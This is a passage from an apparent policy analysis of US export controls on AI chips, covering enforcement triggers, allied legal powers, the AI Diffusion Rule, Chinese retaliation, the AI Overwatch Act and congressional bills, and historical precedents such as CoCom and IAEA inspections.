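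Specific triggers would reduce both problems. BIS could require sellers to report any buyer who orders more servers than its site can power, or who abandons a purchase after being asked about the end user. Abandoned orders are an especially good trigger to start with because the seller no longer has revenue from the sale to protect. A report from the Georgia seller in early 2024 could have alerted other suppliers before the same man tried again.

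### Costs for lawful trade

The law firm Sheppard Mullin complains in *More Guards, No Guides* that the increase in the BIS budget goes almost entirely to enforcement and not to licensing support. The request includes $11.7 million for 38 engineers who help decide licensing questions, but mainly in support of enforcement. The November rule has created new licence applications for five countries, and if those take months, honest buyers will lose business. Letting audited importers skip the licence would ease the delay, provided the audits were good.

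Compliance costs also fall unevenly. A compliance specialist who costs $150,000 a year takes 0.15% of revenue at a reseller with $100 million in sales, but 5% at one with $3 million, which could be its whole profit. Some small resellers would leave the market. BIS would then have fewer companies to watch, but buyers in smaller countries would have less choice and probably pay more.

Congress faced the same complaint about the accounting rules it passed after Enron, and in 2010 it permanently exempted small listed companies from one of the most expensive audits. A similar exemption would be risky for chips because front companies are often small. BIS could instead base compliance duties on the number of chips sold, combining the sales of companies with the same owner, and give small resellers free access to a screening service.

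## Allied support, economic costs and political stability

Hiring more American agents has limited effect because most of the companies in the chip supply chain are abroad, where US officials have no police powers. ASML is Dutch, TSMC is Taiwanese, two of the three big memory makers are Korean, and much of the known smuggling went through South-East Asia. A US official told Reuters that the October 2022 controls "will lose effectiveness over time if other countries don't join us", according to CSIS's *Understanding U.S. Allies' Current Legal Authority*.

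### How far each government's law reaches

The foreign direct product rule lets BIS claim authority over a lithography machine built in the Netherlands or a memory stack made in Korea. Foreign companies mostly obey because they need American parts, software and customers. But to find out what left the Netherlands, BIS needs help from Dutch customs officers, who enforce Dutch law. The rule also gives foreign companies a reason to design American technology out of their products, although this is very hard for advanced chips today.

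When CSIS compared allied laws in early 2025, it found no real equivalent to the foreign direct product rule in any of them. Most allied systems grew out of international agreements on weapons. The main agreement for civilian goods with military uses is the Wassenaar Arrangement. Its members must all agree on every new item, so Russia, which is a member, can block additions. Members may not single out a country. They usually add items only once a year, and a new entry can take up to three years.

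Allies can also list goods on their own authority, and some have gone further since 2025:

| Government | Main powers | Steps since 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Netherlands | Can list goods under EU rules, but has no list of barred companies | Added chip measuring and inspection machines in April 2025 |
| Japan | Can list goods; its list of barred users covers only weapons programmes and some military uses | Widened its checks on conventional-weapons uses in October 2025 |
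| South Korea | Can list goods and users; a separate law protects industrial technology | Negotiated with Washington over its companies' plants in China |
| Taiwan | Can list goods and users; restricts its citizens' work for Chinese chipmakers | Put Huawei and SMIC on its list of restricted buyers in June 2025 |
| Singapore | Enforces internationally agreed controls, but has no duty to enforce American ones | Charged three men with fraud over servers |
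| Malaysia | Can demand permits for goods that are not on its main list | Began requiring permits to export American AI chips in July 2025 |

The Singapore case shows what a government can do without a matching export control. Lying to a supplier is fraud in Singapore regardless of US law, so the police could act on the alleged false statements. They would have had much weaker grounds to act if the sellers had never asked who the servers were for.

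A control that applies only at the border is also easy to avoid. In 2019 Japan began requiring individual licences for exports of some chemicals to South Korean chipmakers. CSIS cites a World Bank analysis which found that Japanese companies moved production to their South Korean subsidiaries. This was legal because Japan had no rule controlling the use of its technology abroad.

Weak laws explain only part of the gap between American and allied controls. The Netherlands and Japan restricted chipmaking machines in 2023 under existing laws, and Japan's dated from 1949. But they announced their plans in March, five months after the American rule. Japan's controls began in July and the Dutch ones in September. Chinese companies stocked up in the meantime. China imported $5 billion of chipmaking machines in June and July 2023, up from $2.9 billion in the same months of 2022, according to a Financial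 Times analysis that CSIS quotes. Most came from the Netherlands and Japan.

Allies also watch what the US government lets its own companies sell. Roll Call's *AI export controls debate rages as Trump, Xi meet* (2026) reports that the Dutch government has objected on ASML's behalf to the MATCH Act, the proposed law on chipmaking machines. It is hard for a Dutch minister to tell ASML to give up Chinese customers while BIS licenses H200s for Alibaba and the US Treasury collects a 25% tariff on them.

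### The AI Diffusion Rule

In January 2025, BIS tried to settle every country's access to AI chips at once with the AI Diffusion Rule. Companies would have had to comply with most of the rule from 15 May.

The rule divided the world into three tiers. The United States and 18 allies, including Japan, the Netherlands, South Korea and Taiwan, kept nearly unrestricted access. China and the other embargoed countries stayed under a near-total ban. All other countries, including India, Israel, Poland and Switzerland, got a quota.

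Each country's basic quota up to the end of 2027 was a total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, or about 50,000 H100s. A government that signed a security agreement with Washington could double its quota. Orders of up to 1,700 H100s a year per company needed no licence and did not count towards the quota.

Large companies could get more chips by accepting security conditions. An approved company based in the middle tier could accumulate the equivalent of about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027. An approved American cloud company had to keep at least half its AI computing power in the United States, and could put at most a quarter outside the allied tier and at most 7% in any one middle-tier country. A company with a million H100s could therefore install up to 70,000 in Malaysia, but to use its whole allowance of 250,000 outside the allied tier, it would have to spread the chips over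 at least four countries.

Nvidia called the rule "unprecedented and misguided". Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, argued that countries unsure of American supply would turn to China. The European Commission also complained, because 17 of the European Union's 27 members were in the middle tier. Poland and Germany share a single market, so a quota that applied to Poland but not Germany looked arbitrary and insulting.

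The rule's supporters included Anthropic, which develops the Claude models. In an April 2025 submission, it backed the rule but asked BIS to lower the 1,700-chip allowance, let middle-tier countries with secure data centres obtain more chips, and spend more on enforcement. The allowance was a weakness because thirty front companies buying 1,700 chips each would get 51,000 a year, more than the basic quota for a whole country up to 2027. Nvidia dismissed some of Anthropic's examples of smuggling as "tall tales".

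Both companies had a commercial interest. Writing about the later fight over legislation, Khawam (2026) notes in *Congress Enters the Chip Wars* that chipmakers profit from sales to China, while AI developers compete with the Chinese firms that would use the chips.

Two days before the May deadline, BIS announced that it would not enforce the rule. It said the rule would have burdened companies and damaged relations with dozens of countries by giving them second-class status. The formal repeal came in November 2026.

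The rule lost political support because BIS ranked friendly governments in public, gave most of them little say and left the new administration to defend the result. Nobody ever had to comply with the quotas, so there is no evidence on whether they would have reduced smuggling or pushed countries towards Huawei. A quota might at least have exposed a build-up of chips as large as the one at Megaspeed, the Singapore cloud company.

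BIS also kept licensing by destination when it repealed the rule. The same document created the licence requirement for Singapore, Malaysia and three other countries. A shorter list of countries is easier to administer and offends fewer governments, though these five have the same complaint that Poland had.

### Offers and threats

After dropping the quotas, the Trump administration negotiated with governments one at a time. The United Arab Emirates has gained the most from this. Its main AI company, G42, once had close ties to Chinese suppliers. When Microsoft invested $1.5 billion in G42 in April 2024, the two companies signed a binding security assurance agreement that they had negotiated with the US and UAE governments. G42 also said it was removing Huawei equipment and selling its Chinese investments.

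In November 2025 the Commerce Department authorised the UAE's G42 and Saudi Arabia's Humain to each buy the equivalent of up to 35,000 Nvidia GB300 chips, subject to security and reporting conditions. If each GB300 counts as one B300, with a TPP of about 60,000, G42's share totals about 2.1 billion TPP, or 2.7 times the basic quota the Diffusion Rule would have given the whole UAE.

Assured access to chips is valuable because data centres take years to plan. Suppose a company spends $1 billion on buildings and power and sees a 20% chance that a new US rule will delay its chips by a year. At an interest rate of 10%, leaving the buildings idle for a year would cost $100 million, so the risk has an expected cost of $20 million. The company should be willing to spend up to that much on cameras, audits and customer checks in return for a reliable promise of supply. By offering that promise, the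 US government can improve security without having to punish anyone.

The promise has to be reliable, though, and the record is mixed. In December 2025 the State Department launched Pax Silica, a group of countries that agreed to cooperate on supply chains for AI, from minerals to chips. Singapore, Japan and South Korea signed its non-binding declaration, while the Netherlands attended the launch without signing. Less than a year later, BIS put Singapore on its list of five countries with an unacceptable risk of diversion. The list also includes Malaysia, which had promised in an October 2025 trade agreement to cooperate on export controls.

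BIS has reasons for this, since chips kept being diverted through both countries. But a government deciding whether to sign the next agreement will notice that signing did not protect the last two countries that did so.

In the November rule, BIS relies more on threats against countries that tolerate evasion, such as restricting imports from them or adding the companies involved to the Entity List. The threat to blacklist a company is credible because BIS does it regularly. Restricting imports from Malaysia would be much more awkward, because Intel and other American companies package and test chips there.

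Threats are probably necessary where local firms profit from diverting chips, because those firms would lose money by cooperating. Offers suit governments that want large data centres and will keep needing new chips to fill them. Washington's leverage over the Emirates is greatest now, while G42 is waiting for its next shipment, and will shrink if the company gets all the chips it needs.

### What the controls cost American companies

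*Geopolitical Risk and Decoupling* (Crosignani, Han and colleagues, 2024), a study for the Federal Reserve Bank of New York, examined American suppliers whose Chinese customers came under export controls. The suppliers' shares fell by about 2.5% relative to the market around the announcements, a combined loss of $130 billion. Their profits and employment also fell, and the economists found no sign that they were replacing those customers with others in the United States or friendly countries. The study is the best evidence that export controls hurt the companies that have to obey them, although it covered controls on far more than AI chips, and a short-term fall in share prices can overstate a lasting loss.

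Critics argue that the damage also weakens America's technological lead, because chip companies pay for research out of sales. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation (ITIF), a Washington think tank with funding from technology companies, estimated in *Decoupling Risks* (2025) that losing the entire Chinese market would cost American chip companies $77 billion in sales in the first year and reduce their research spending by about a quarter.

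That estimate assumes a complete break with China, including an end to sales of ordinary chips that no US rule restricts. It is a reasonable warning about where escalation could lead but a poor measure of the effects of the controls on AI chips.

Nvidia's revenue rose from $27 billion in the financial year that ended in January 2023 to $130.5 billion two years later, while the controls were in force. The April 2025 restriction on the H20 led to a charge of $4.5 billion, about 3% of the previous year's revenue. Roll Call reports that H200 sales in China made up less than 1% of Nvidia's data-centre revenue in the second quarter of 2026.

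Nvidia loses little from export controls as long as it can sell every chip that TSMC makes for it, because other customers buy the chips that don't go to China. This would no longer hold if supply caught up with demand. Toolmakers are less protected because China is a larger share of their business.

Nvidia's stronger argument is that Chinese engineers who cannot buy its chips learn to use Huawei's software tools instead, because developers write programs for the chips they have. Other countries may later adopt those tools along with Huawei's chips. The loss would come years later and outside China, so it would not appear in current sales figures. But Huawei currently cannot meet demand even in China, which limits its exports.

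### Chinese countermeasures

China's ambassador to the Netherlands warned that Beijing "won't just swallow" Dutch restrictions, and China has since shown that it can retaliate. According to CSIS, it has passed at least five laws on economic security since 2020. It can now restrict named foreign companies and goods made abroad, much as the United States does, while allied governments mostly lack these powers.

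In December 2024 China banned exports of gallium and germanium, two metals used in chips, to the United States. The ban came one day after BIS issued its controls on memory and chipmaking tools, and was almost certainly retaliation. The US Geological Survey had estimated that a total cut-off of both metals would cost the United States about $3.4 billion, which is small relative to its economy.

Rare earths gave Beijing much more leverage, because carmakers and arms manufacturers need magnets made from them and China dominates production. It began requiring export licences for seven rare earths in April 2025, mainly in response to American tariffs. A magnet shortage forced Ford to close a Chicago factory for a week in May. BIS then announced the Affiliates Rule, which extended restrictions to companies owned by listed parties. Ten days later, in October, China announced licence requirements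 for foreign-made goods containing even small amounts of Chinese rare earths, so both governments now claimed authority over trade in third countries.

Allies are also exposed to Chinese retaliation. In September 2025 the Dutch government took control of major decisions at Nexperia, a Chinese-owned chipmaker in the Netherlands. Beijing then blocked exports from Nexperia's Chinese factory, and European carmakers began to run short of cheap, basic chips. In November the Dutch government suspended the order that gave it this control. Nexperia does not make AI chips, but any minister asked to tighten controls on ASML will remember how China responded.

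### Reversals and trade bargaining

The rare-earth dispute ended in a trade after Presidents Trump and Xi met in October 2025. China suspended its October rules, and BIS suspended the Affiliates Rule. The trade was valuable to the White House because a long magnet shortage could have closed many more factories. But Beijing also learned that retaliation can get an export control suspended, so it now has a reason to retaliate against the next one and to increase its control over the supply of other materials beforehand.

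Khawam describes the change as a departure from Washington's long-standing position that national security controls are not open to negotiation. For example, the administration restricted the H20 in April 2025 and agreed to allow sales again in July, by which time Nvidia had written off much of its H20 inventory. Beijing then told Chinese companies not to buy the chip, possibly to protect Chinese chipmakers and to hold out for something better. In December the administration offered Beijing the H200.

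Chuck Schumer, the Democratic leader in the Senate, accused Trump in September 2026 of being the first president to have "negotiated away our export controls". A White House spokesman replied that the administration had the most rigorous controls in modern history, according to Roll Call. Each could cite an example, since the administration loosened its policy on H200s in January 2026 and tightened its policy on rented chips in November. After the November change, John Moolenaar, who had objected to the H200 sales, declared that America's most advanced chips were "simply not for sale to our foremost enemy" (Select Committee on the CCP's *Commerce Rule Closes Loophole China Was Exploiting* (2026)).

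Frequent reversals make compliance less attractive. A distributor may spend heavily on new customer checks only for BIS to drop the rule, while a competitor that waited has saved the money. Chinese buyers learn to stockpile whenever sales are legal. An American company planning a data centre in Malaysia, or a Korean company equipping a factory in China, has to guess which controls Washington might impose or trade away before the project is finished.

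Trust also matters commercially. In September 2026, industry groups whose members include Nvidia, AMD, OpenAI and Google urged Congress not to include the Chip Security Act, which would require tracking of exported chips, in the defence bill. They argued that even "creating the impression" of more government control over American technology was harmful. The same reasoning applies to sudden changes in who may buy that technology.

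### The AI Overwatch Act

Many members of Congress want to take some of these decisions away from the president. The AI Overwatch Act passed the House Foreign Affairs Committee in January 2026 by 42 votes to 2. Its sponsor, Brian Mast, is the committee's Republican chairman, but the White House's AI adviser, David Sacks, opposed the bill and replied "Correct" to a social media post that called it an attack on the president's authority.

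A Senate version followed on 30 April. The U.S. Senate's *AI OVERWATCH Act* (2026) would divide AI chips into a "covered" group, which BIS could license for China after notifying Congress, and a "restricted" group, which it could never license. The limits would work out like this:

| Chip | Result under the April 2026 Senate bill | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| H20 | Notice to Congress | Memory bandwidth above 1,400 gigabytes a second |
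| H200 | Notice to Congress | On sale before 2026, with a TPP below 21,000 |
| B200 | Banned | TPP above 21,000 |
| New data-centre chip as fast as an H200 | Banned | First marketed after 1 January 2026, with a TPP of 4,800 or more |
| New data-centre chip with the H20's specifications | Notice to Congress | Below the performance limits for a ban |
| Card not designed or marketed for data centres | Not covered | Exempt at any speed |

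The cut-off date is a clever way to stop Nvidia from designing new products around the limits. However, the rule for new chips is based on processing performance, not memory bandwidth, so a new chip like the H20 would escape the ban. Khawam therefore goes slightly too far in concluding from the similar House text that companies could no longer design around the limits. The bill also would not cover workstation cards, which Chinese companies have ordered by the million, though BIS's own limits would still apply to the faster ones.

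BIS would have to send two congressional committees the licence application for a covered chip 30 days before approving it, or 60 days in the summer. It would also have to certify that "verifiable and enforceable mechanisms" would keep the buyer from supporting China's military, intelligence, surveillance or cyber capabilities, even indirectly. Officials could hardly certify that honestly about Alibaba or Tencent, because both are designated as Chinese military companies. These requirements could therefore amount to a ban on sales to the largest buyers.

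The bill would cancel existing licences for China and freeze new ones until 14 days after the administration gave Congress a strategy for winning the AI race. It also borrows from the Diffusion Rule by letting trusted American companies send chips to most other countries without a licence, but only if they keep at least half of their AI computing power in the United States.

By July the ban had become temporary. The version that Senator Jim Banks placed in the Senate's defence bill would extend the existing ban on the most advanced chips for 18 months, according to his *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026). Banks, a Republican, presented it as support for Trump's policy. That was mostly accurate, since BIS already refuses to license Blackwell chips for China, but the law would limit the president's freedom to offer them to Xi. If the 18 months began in December 2026, they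 would end in June 2028, seven months before Trump leaves office.

### The defence bill

Congress passes a defence policy bill every year, so members attach measures to it that might never get a vote on their own. The House text of 8 December 2026 contains the AI Overwatch Act, the Chip Security Act and the MATCH Act. Shepardson and Freifeld report that it would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips. That requirement would give BIS's November rule on rented chips firmer support. Tim Scott, the chairman of the Senate Banking Committee, had cleared the three bills for inclusion the week before, according to The Business Times.

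The Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) released its own text the same day. Cole (2026), in *Competing defense bills emerge*, reported on 9 December that the two chambers had failed to agree on a compromise and introduced different versions. Both chambers must pass the same text before it can go to the president.

The chip measures have better prospects than a year ago but could still be dropped. In 2025 the Senate passed the GAIN AI Act, which would have made chipmakers serve American customers before Chinese ones, but negotiators removed it from the final defence bill after Nvidia and the White House lobbied against it. Nvidia is in a weaker position this time because its chief executive has just faced hostile questions in Congress about Megaspeed.

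### Law or regulation

A statutory ban is harder to trade away than a BIS rule. The president can quickly drop a BIS rule, as happened with the Diffusion Rule, but would need Congress to lift a statutory ban. Allies and companies could therefore plan with more confidence under a statute.

Laws can also outlast the reasons for them. After a scandal over technology transfers to China, Congress moved commercial satellites onto the stricter arms-export list in its defence bill for 1999. European manufacturers began advertising satellites without American parts, and American companies lost market share, although how much of that loss the law caused is disputed. Congress did not let the president move satellites back until 2013.

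Khawam would therefore prefer notice and review to a ban, even for the best chips. The model is the Arms Export Control Act, which has required notice of major arms sales since 1976. Members of Congress have introduced about 300 resolutions to block sales, and none has succeeded, because the president can veto them. Congress has more influence earlier, when officials consult the committees privately and usually hold back a sale if a senior member objects. That custom depends on goodwill, and in February 2025 the administration ignored an objection and went ahead with $8 billion of arms sales to Israel.

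This is a weak basis for chip controls, because Congress would be supervising an administration that wants to sell the chips. A ban avoids the problem, which is presumably why the sponsors chose one for the most powerful chips.

The April Senate bill usefully combines the two approaches. BIS could not change the bill's numbers until two years after the administration submitted its strategy. But the covered group also includes anything in 3A090, BIS's entry for AI chips, so BIS could apparently add chips at any time by amending that entry. It could tighten the controls quickly, as it does now, but loosening them would take longer and require other agencies to agree. The ban would be less flexible, because BIS could not add to the restricted group during those two years.

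An expiry date is a simpler protection against an outdated ban, because Congress has to vote again to keep the ban in place. But eighteen months is very short. A Chinese company could plan its next data centre around the date, and Nvidia could start lobbying against renewal as soon as the law took effect.

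## Anticipating evasion before a rule takes effect

A company that can plan its purchases around the date a ban expires can also plan them around a rule BIS is still drafting. BIS could work out how to get around its draft before companies do.

### Attacking the draft

Companies hire "red teams" to break into their own computer systems before a criminal does. Yew, Marino and Venkatasubramanian (2025) apply the idea to the European Union's AI Act in *Red Teaming AI Policy*. They look for ways a company can save money by obeying the letter of a law while defeating its purpose. It can stay outside the law's scope, fit itself into an exemption or move into a category with lighter duties. When the EU began regulating genetically modified crops, for example, seed producers altered their plants with radiation and chemicals, which the rules didn't cover. Japan killed about 330 whales a year under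 an exemption for scientific research.

Chip controls have had similar problems. Before December 2024, they had a gap in scope. According to CSIS, a toolmaker that could not ship a machine from the United States to an advanced Chinese factory could legally sell the same machine from a plant abroad if no Americans took part. SMIC exploited the way the rules categorized factories by connecting an advanced factory to an older, less restricted one with an overhead track that carried wafers between them. BIS responded by making such physical links a red flag.

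To test a draft, BIS could give it to a dozen chip designers, trade lawyers and former investigators, and ask each for the cheapest lawful way around it. BIS would then either change the text or accept the gap and prepare a response. These reviewers would probably have foreseen the A800, since anyone with the A100's datasheet could see that slower connections would take the chip outside the October 2022 rule. Nvidia unveiled the A800 about a month after that rule came out. They might well have missed the H20, because fewer people in 2023 expected running models to matter as much as it now does.

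The people who know most about designing around a limit tend to work for companies that would profit from seeing the draft rule. BIS already has technical advisory committees whose members sign nondisclosure agreements. But in 2025 it restricted public access to the committees, and its head, Jeffrey Kessler, told staff to limit conversations with companies, according to Export Compliance Daily's *BIS Limiting Public Access to Advisory Committees, Sparking Industry Concerns* (2025). Engineers from national laboratories and retired designers would have fewer conflicts of interest but would know less about unreleased products.

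BIS also needs staff who can judge the team's findings and rewrite the rule. Timura and Toussaint (2026), in *Opportunities Amid The Challenges Of Trump's BIS Shake-Up*, report that many senior career officials have left and that BIS now prefers shorter, less technical rules. Matthew Borman, a former senior official, said the agency struggles to keep employees partly because industry pays more (Export Compliance Daily, *Former Official*, 2025).

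### Watching for early signs

A red flag helps a seller judge a single order, while an early-warning system would monitor the whole market for newly registered companies buying thousands of chips, sudden trade through a country with few data centres, and changes in black-market prices.

Prices are the quickest of these to collect, because sellers in China advertise openly. If the price of an H200 in China rises after a new rule, the rule is probably making chips scarcer, and the reward for smuggling is growing. If the price falls without new legal supply, smuggled chips may be reaching buyers, or buyers may have found something better, so BIS would need to check prices against other evidence.

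Most companies that look suspicious will be honest. Suppose 2,000 new companies buy AI chips in a year and 40 of them divert their chips. A warning sign that appears in 80% of the diverters and 10% of the honest buyers would flag 32 diverters and 196 honest companies, so only one in seven flagged companies would be diverting chips. If BIS investigated only companies that also showed a second, unrelated sign of the same quality, it would investigate about 26 diverters and 20 honest companies. That list is manageable, but it misses 14 diverters. In practice, the signs are also often related, since a fast-growing start-up is likely to show several at once.

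Officials also have to share what they find. Export Compliance Daily (2024) describes a proposal for specialist units that would each include two to four American experts. A customs officer who noticed a suspicious shipment could consult a unit immediately, and the unit would send a redacted warning to partner countries. This would be much faster than waiting for trade statistics, but it would require new security clearances, and customs and intelligence agencies would have to be willing to share information.

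With a fixed review date, someone has to look at the evidence. BIS could commit to comparing prices, new buyers and rental sizes with its predictions 90 days after every major rule, and to publishing its decision. A scheduled review gives buyers less reason to stockpile than a scheduled change to a threshold, because they do not know in advance which way the rule will move.

### Legal tools for acting quickly

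Some rules work before officials know who is evading them. A presumption, such as the one that foundries must overcome, applies from the first order and requires the seller to show that a transaction is harmless. How fair this is depends on the proof BIS accepts. A company can plan around a measurement, but if it needs official approval, it may wait months without knowing the answer.

Catch-all controls apply to items that are not otherwise restricted, if the seller knows they are for a barred use. They can cover a new product on the day it goes on sale. BIS has had one for supercomputers in China since October 2022. The rule defines a supercomputer partly as a system that can do 200,000 trillion 32-bit operations a second in a space about half the size of an Olympic swimming pool. An H20 does 44 trillion, so about 4,550 of them in that space would qualify, even though the H20 was designed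 to stay below the limits for individual chips. The Institute for Progress argued in 2025 that at least one Chinese buyer had very likely broken this rule. Nvidia kept selling the H20, which shows that catch-all controls are hard to enforce, because BIS has to find out what the buyer built and prove that the seller knew.

In July 2024, BIS proposed extending its catch-all controls to "military support", intelligence and foreign-security users, according to the National Law Review's *U.S. Department of Commerce Proposes Expanded Export Controls* (2024). Wider categories leave fewer gaps, but they make it harder for sellers to know whether an ordinary customer falls into one.

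The fastest tool is an "is informed" letter, which tells one company that a particular export now needs a licence and can take effect the day it arrives. The government does not publish these letters, which often precede broader restrictions, according to Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic "Export Controls Directive"* (2026). BIS sent letters to chip companies before the October 2022 rule. A lawyer quoted in Export Compliance Daily's *BIS More Frequently Sending Is-Informed Letters, Lawyer Says* (2023) complained that the items they cover are not on the control list and that companies are not treated equally. A competitor that has received no letter may be free to make the sale.

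In June 2026 the Commerce Department used such a letter on AI models instead of chips. It told Anthropic to get a licence before giving any foreign person access to its Mythos and Fable models, even inside the United States. Anthropic could not separate foreign users from American ones quickly enough, so it shut the models down for everyone. *Sovereign by necessity?* (Woodward and Rogoyski, 2026) points out that businesses and governments in allied countries lost access without warning.

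The legal basis was also shaky. Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) notes that BIS had long held that remote access to software is not an export, and that a customer of Anthropic sued. Kessler told Congress that no other agency had reviewed the letter or was required to (S&P Global (2026)). Two weeks after sending the letter, Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick exempted some trusted users of Mythos, and he later withdrew the controls altogether (Fox Business, *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions* (2026)). The episode shows that a letter can work quickly but can do a lot of damage when nobody outside the department has reviewed it.

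A letter would be fairer if it expired after, say, 90 days unless BIS published a rule that applied to every seller. Mayer Brown suggest a more public option, the control list's holding category, 0Y521. BIS created it for sensitive technologies that do not yet have their own entry. A classification there lasts a year unless BIS extends it. In January 2020 BIS used the category for software that helps train neural networks to analyse satellite images. Every company could read the description, which is a big advantage over a private letter.

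The commerce secretary can also quickly add countries to the five that need licences. This requires consulting only the secretary of state or the national security adviser, which could take only days, but governments and data-centre operators have no published criteria to plan around. BIS could reduce that uncertainty without slowing the process by publishing what would trigger an addition, such as server imports far above what a country's data centres can power.

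### Public comment and stockpiling

Public comment can keep BIS from adopting a bad rule. In May 2015, BIS published a draft control on "intrusion software". Security researchers pointed out that the draft would also cover tools they used to find and fix flaws, and BIS abandoned it. The United States then renegotiated the underlying international agreement, and BIS issued a much narrower rule in 2021.

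But buyers can also use a draft to learn what to stockpile. Suppose BIS allows two months for comments on a rule that would stop all sales of a component to China, and Chinese companies triple their purchases during that time. They get six months' normal supply. If BIS instead acts at once but leaves a gap that lets through half the normal supply for a year, the companies also get six months' worth. Taking comments is the better choice if buyers can only double their purchases, or if the gap would have been larger. It is clearly worse if commenters miss the gap.

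How much buyers can stockpile depends on the product. Memory makers had stock to sell before the December 2024 controls, whereas Nvidia often cannot meet ordinary demand for its newest chips. Nobody can store rented computing power, although a cloud company can buy extra chips before a rule on rentals begins. BIS can consult on customer checks with even less risk, since there is little to hoard. It therefore has a good case for acting on memory and machines immediately, without seeking comments, but a weaker case for doing so on reporting forms or how to count linked data centres.

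BIS has mostly used interim rules for these controls. The November 2026 rule took effect three days after BIS released it. Comments close on 19 January 2027, 29 days before existing data centres must have their licences, so BIS has little time to correct mistakes before they affect those centres. The AI Diffusion Rule gave companies four months to prepare, but Sandler, Travis & Rosenberg's *Tougher Export Controls, New License Exceptions Aim to Protect AI* shows that comments were due on 15 May 2025, the day companies had to start complying with most of the rule.

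The government can also use a letter to impose a licence requirement on a company before a new rule takes effect. BIS released its new chip limits on 17 October 2023, to take effect on 16 November (National Law Review (2023)). Six days later, the government told Nvidia that the licence requirement applied to its data-centre chips immediately. That left Chinese buyers less than a week to stock up instead of a month.

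The H20 restriction came with no public notice. NVIDIA (2025) reports that the government informed it on 9 April 2025, and that it sold $4.6 billion of H20s that quarter. Buyers could not rush in new orders, but the company was left with unsold chips. A company that fears such losses may hold less stock for China, which suits BIS, but it may also sell its existing stock faster, against BIS's aims.

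BIS can also ask for advice before it has a draft. In November 2018 it published a list of 14 kinds of emerging technology, including AI, and asked how to define the ones that mattered for national security. The notice gave buyers no numbers to plan around, but the rules that followed came slowly, one technology at a time. For chips, BIS could ask publicly how to measure performance while keeping the proposed limit and its date confidential.

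### Goods rerouted to Russia

After Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine in February 2022, the United States and its allies cut off most exports of military value to Russia. Maxim Chupilkin, Beata Javorcik and Alexander Plekhanov, economists at the European Bank for Reconstruction and Development, found that Western exports to the Caucasus and Central Asia then rose, particularly exports of sanctioned goods. An early-warning system should look for such increases, because little in Kyrgyzstan's economy, for example, could explain a sudden need for these goods.

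The United States, the EU, Japan and Britain drew up a common list of the goods Russia needed most for its weapons. By February 2024 the list had 50 customs codes, with four types of integrated circuit in the top tier. Bank clerks and customs officers could check payments and shipments against the codes without any technical knowledge of weapons.

The list helped officials focus, but it did not stop the trade. The KSE Institute in Kyiv calculated that Russia imported about $8.8 billion of the listed goods in the first ten months of 2023, only about 10% less than before the invasion. Evasion was expensive, though. Bank of Finland researchers found that Chinese suppliers' prices for controlled goods rose by 87% in Russia between 2021 and 2024, compared with 9% elsewhere.

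AI chips should be easier to track than these goods. Many of the components in Russian weapons are cheap, old and made by the million, while an H200 costs tens of thousands of dollars and has its own cryptographic key. But Russia needs the components inside its missiles, whereas a Chinese company can remotely use an AI chip that never leaves Thailand. Customs codes also work less well for AI servers, because ordinary computers share the same codes. Bloomberg reported in October 2024 that an Indian pharmaceutical company had shipped 1,111 high-end Dell servers, worth about $300 million, to Russia. The customs code would have looked ordinary, but it would have been unusual for a pharmaceutical company to export servers.

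### Iraq's undeclared nuclear sites

International Atomic Energy Agency inspectors visited Iraq regularly in the 1980s to check its declared nuclear material. After the 1991 Gulf War, they discovered that Iraq had been running a large secret programme to enrich uranium. Some of the work had taken place at Tuwaitha, the site they had been visiting, in buildings they had no routine right to enter.

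The IAEA began to check whether everything it knew about a country was consistent. It took environmental samples, studied satellite images and looked at countries' imports. In 1992, samples from North Korea indicated that it had separated plutonium more often than it had declared. An agreement called the Additional Protocol, which the IAEA's board approved in 1997, requires countries to declare much more of their nuclear industry and gives inspectors access to more places, usually at 24 hours' notice. More than 140 countries have brought it into force.

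BIS could similarly check trade and electricity figures against what it finds at declared sites, but it would have less evidence. Training an AI model leaves no trace on a building like the particles from uranium enrichment, which inspectors can collect with a cotton swab. BIS also has no treaty right to enter a foreign data centre. *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI* (2025) proposes a Secure Chips Agreement that would begin with a registry and eventually withhold the best chips from countries that did not join.

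Even a treaty right to inspect does not guarantee access. North Korea refused to let inspectors into two sites after they took samples in 1992, and Iran stopped applying the Additional Protocol in 2021. Better detection gave other governments earlier warning, but it did not make either country cooperate.

### CoCom and the milling machines

From 1949 to 1994, the United States and its allies coordinated their export controls on the Soviet bloc through a committee in Paris called CoCom. It had no treaty, and each member enforced the rules under its own law.

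In 1982 and 1983 Toshiba Machine of Japan delivered four large milling machines to a shipyard in Leningrad. The machines could shape submarine propellers along nine axes at once, using computerised controls from Kongsberg, a Norwegian state-owned arms company. Toshiba Machine had described them on its licence application as a much simpler model that CoCom allowed, and nobody checked the machines against the paperwork before they were shipped.

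An employee of the trading company involved reported the sale to CoCom in December 1985. Japanese officials initially accepted Toshiba Machine's denial, and police made no arrests until 1987. Two Toshiba Machine executives received suspended sentences. Congress restricted imports from the companies involved and barred the parent company, Toshiba, from US government contracts for three years. Japan lengthened its prison terms for export violations and hired more licensing staff.

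The case is good evidence for inspecting goods before export and taking informants seriously. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, but the submarines had begun getting quieter before the machines arrived, so the case is weaker evidence that the sale was a disaster.

CoCom also had advantages that today's allies lack. Its members agreed on the main threat and sold relatively little advanced technology to the Soviet Union, while China is one of ASML's largest customers. Exceptions to the strictest controls needed unanimous consent, so the United States could block another member's sale. It now has no veto over Dutch exports and has to rely on applying its own law abroad. Kevin Wolf, a former head of export administration at the Commerce Department, has called since 2022 for a new arrangement among allies, but BIS would still need someone to inspect shipments under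 such an arrangement.

### Four of today's boundaries

The table applies the method to four boundaries in the current rules:

| Boundary | Likely response | Early sign | Prepared answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data-centre limit of 12,000,000 TPP for Chinese customers | Customers spread rentals across unrelated providers | Many rentals just below the limit | Reports from half the limit upwards, added up by ultimate parent |
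| Exemption for cards not designed or marketed for data centres | Cloud companies buy workstation cards in bulk | Orders far larger than a buyer's office needs | A yearly cap per buyer, with a licence above it |
| Licences for five countries with high diversion risk | Trade moves to other hubs | New importers, and more servers than local data centres can power | Published criteria and a drafted order adding the country |
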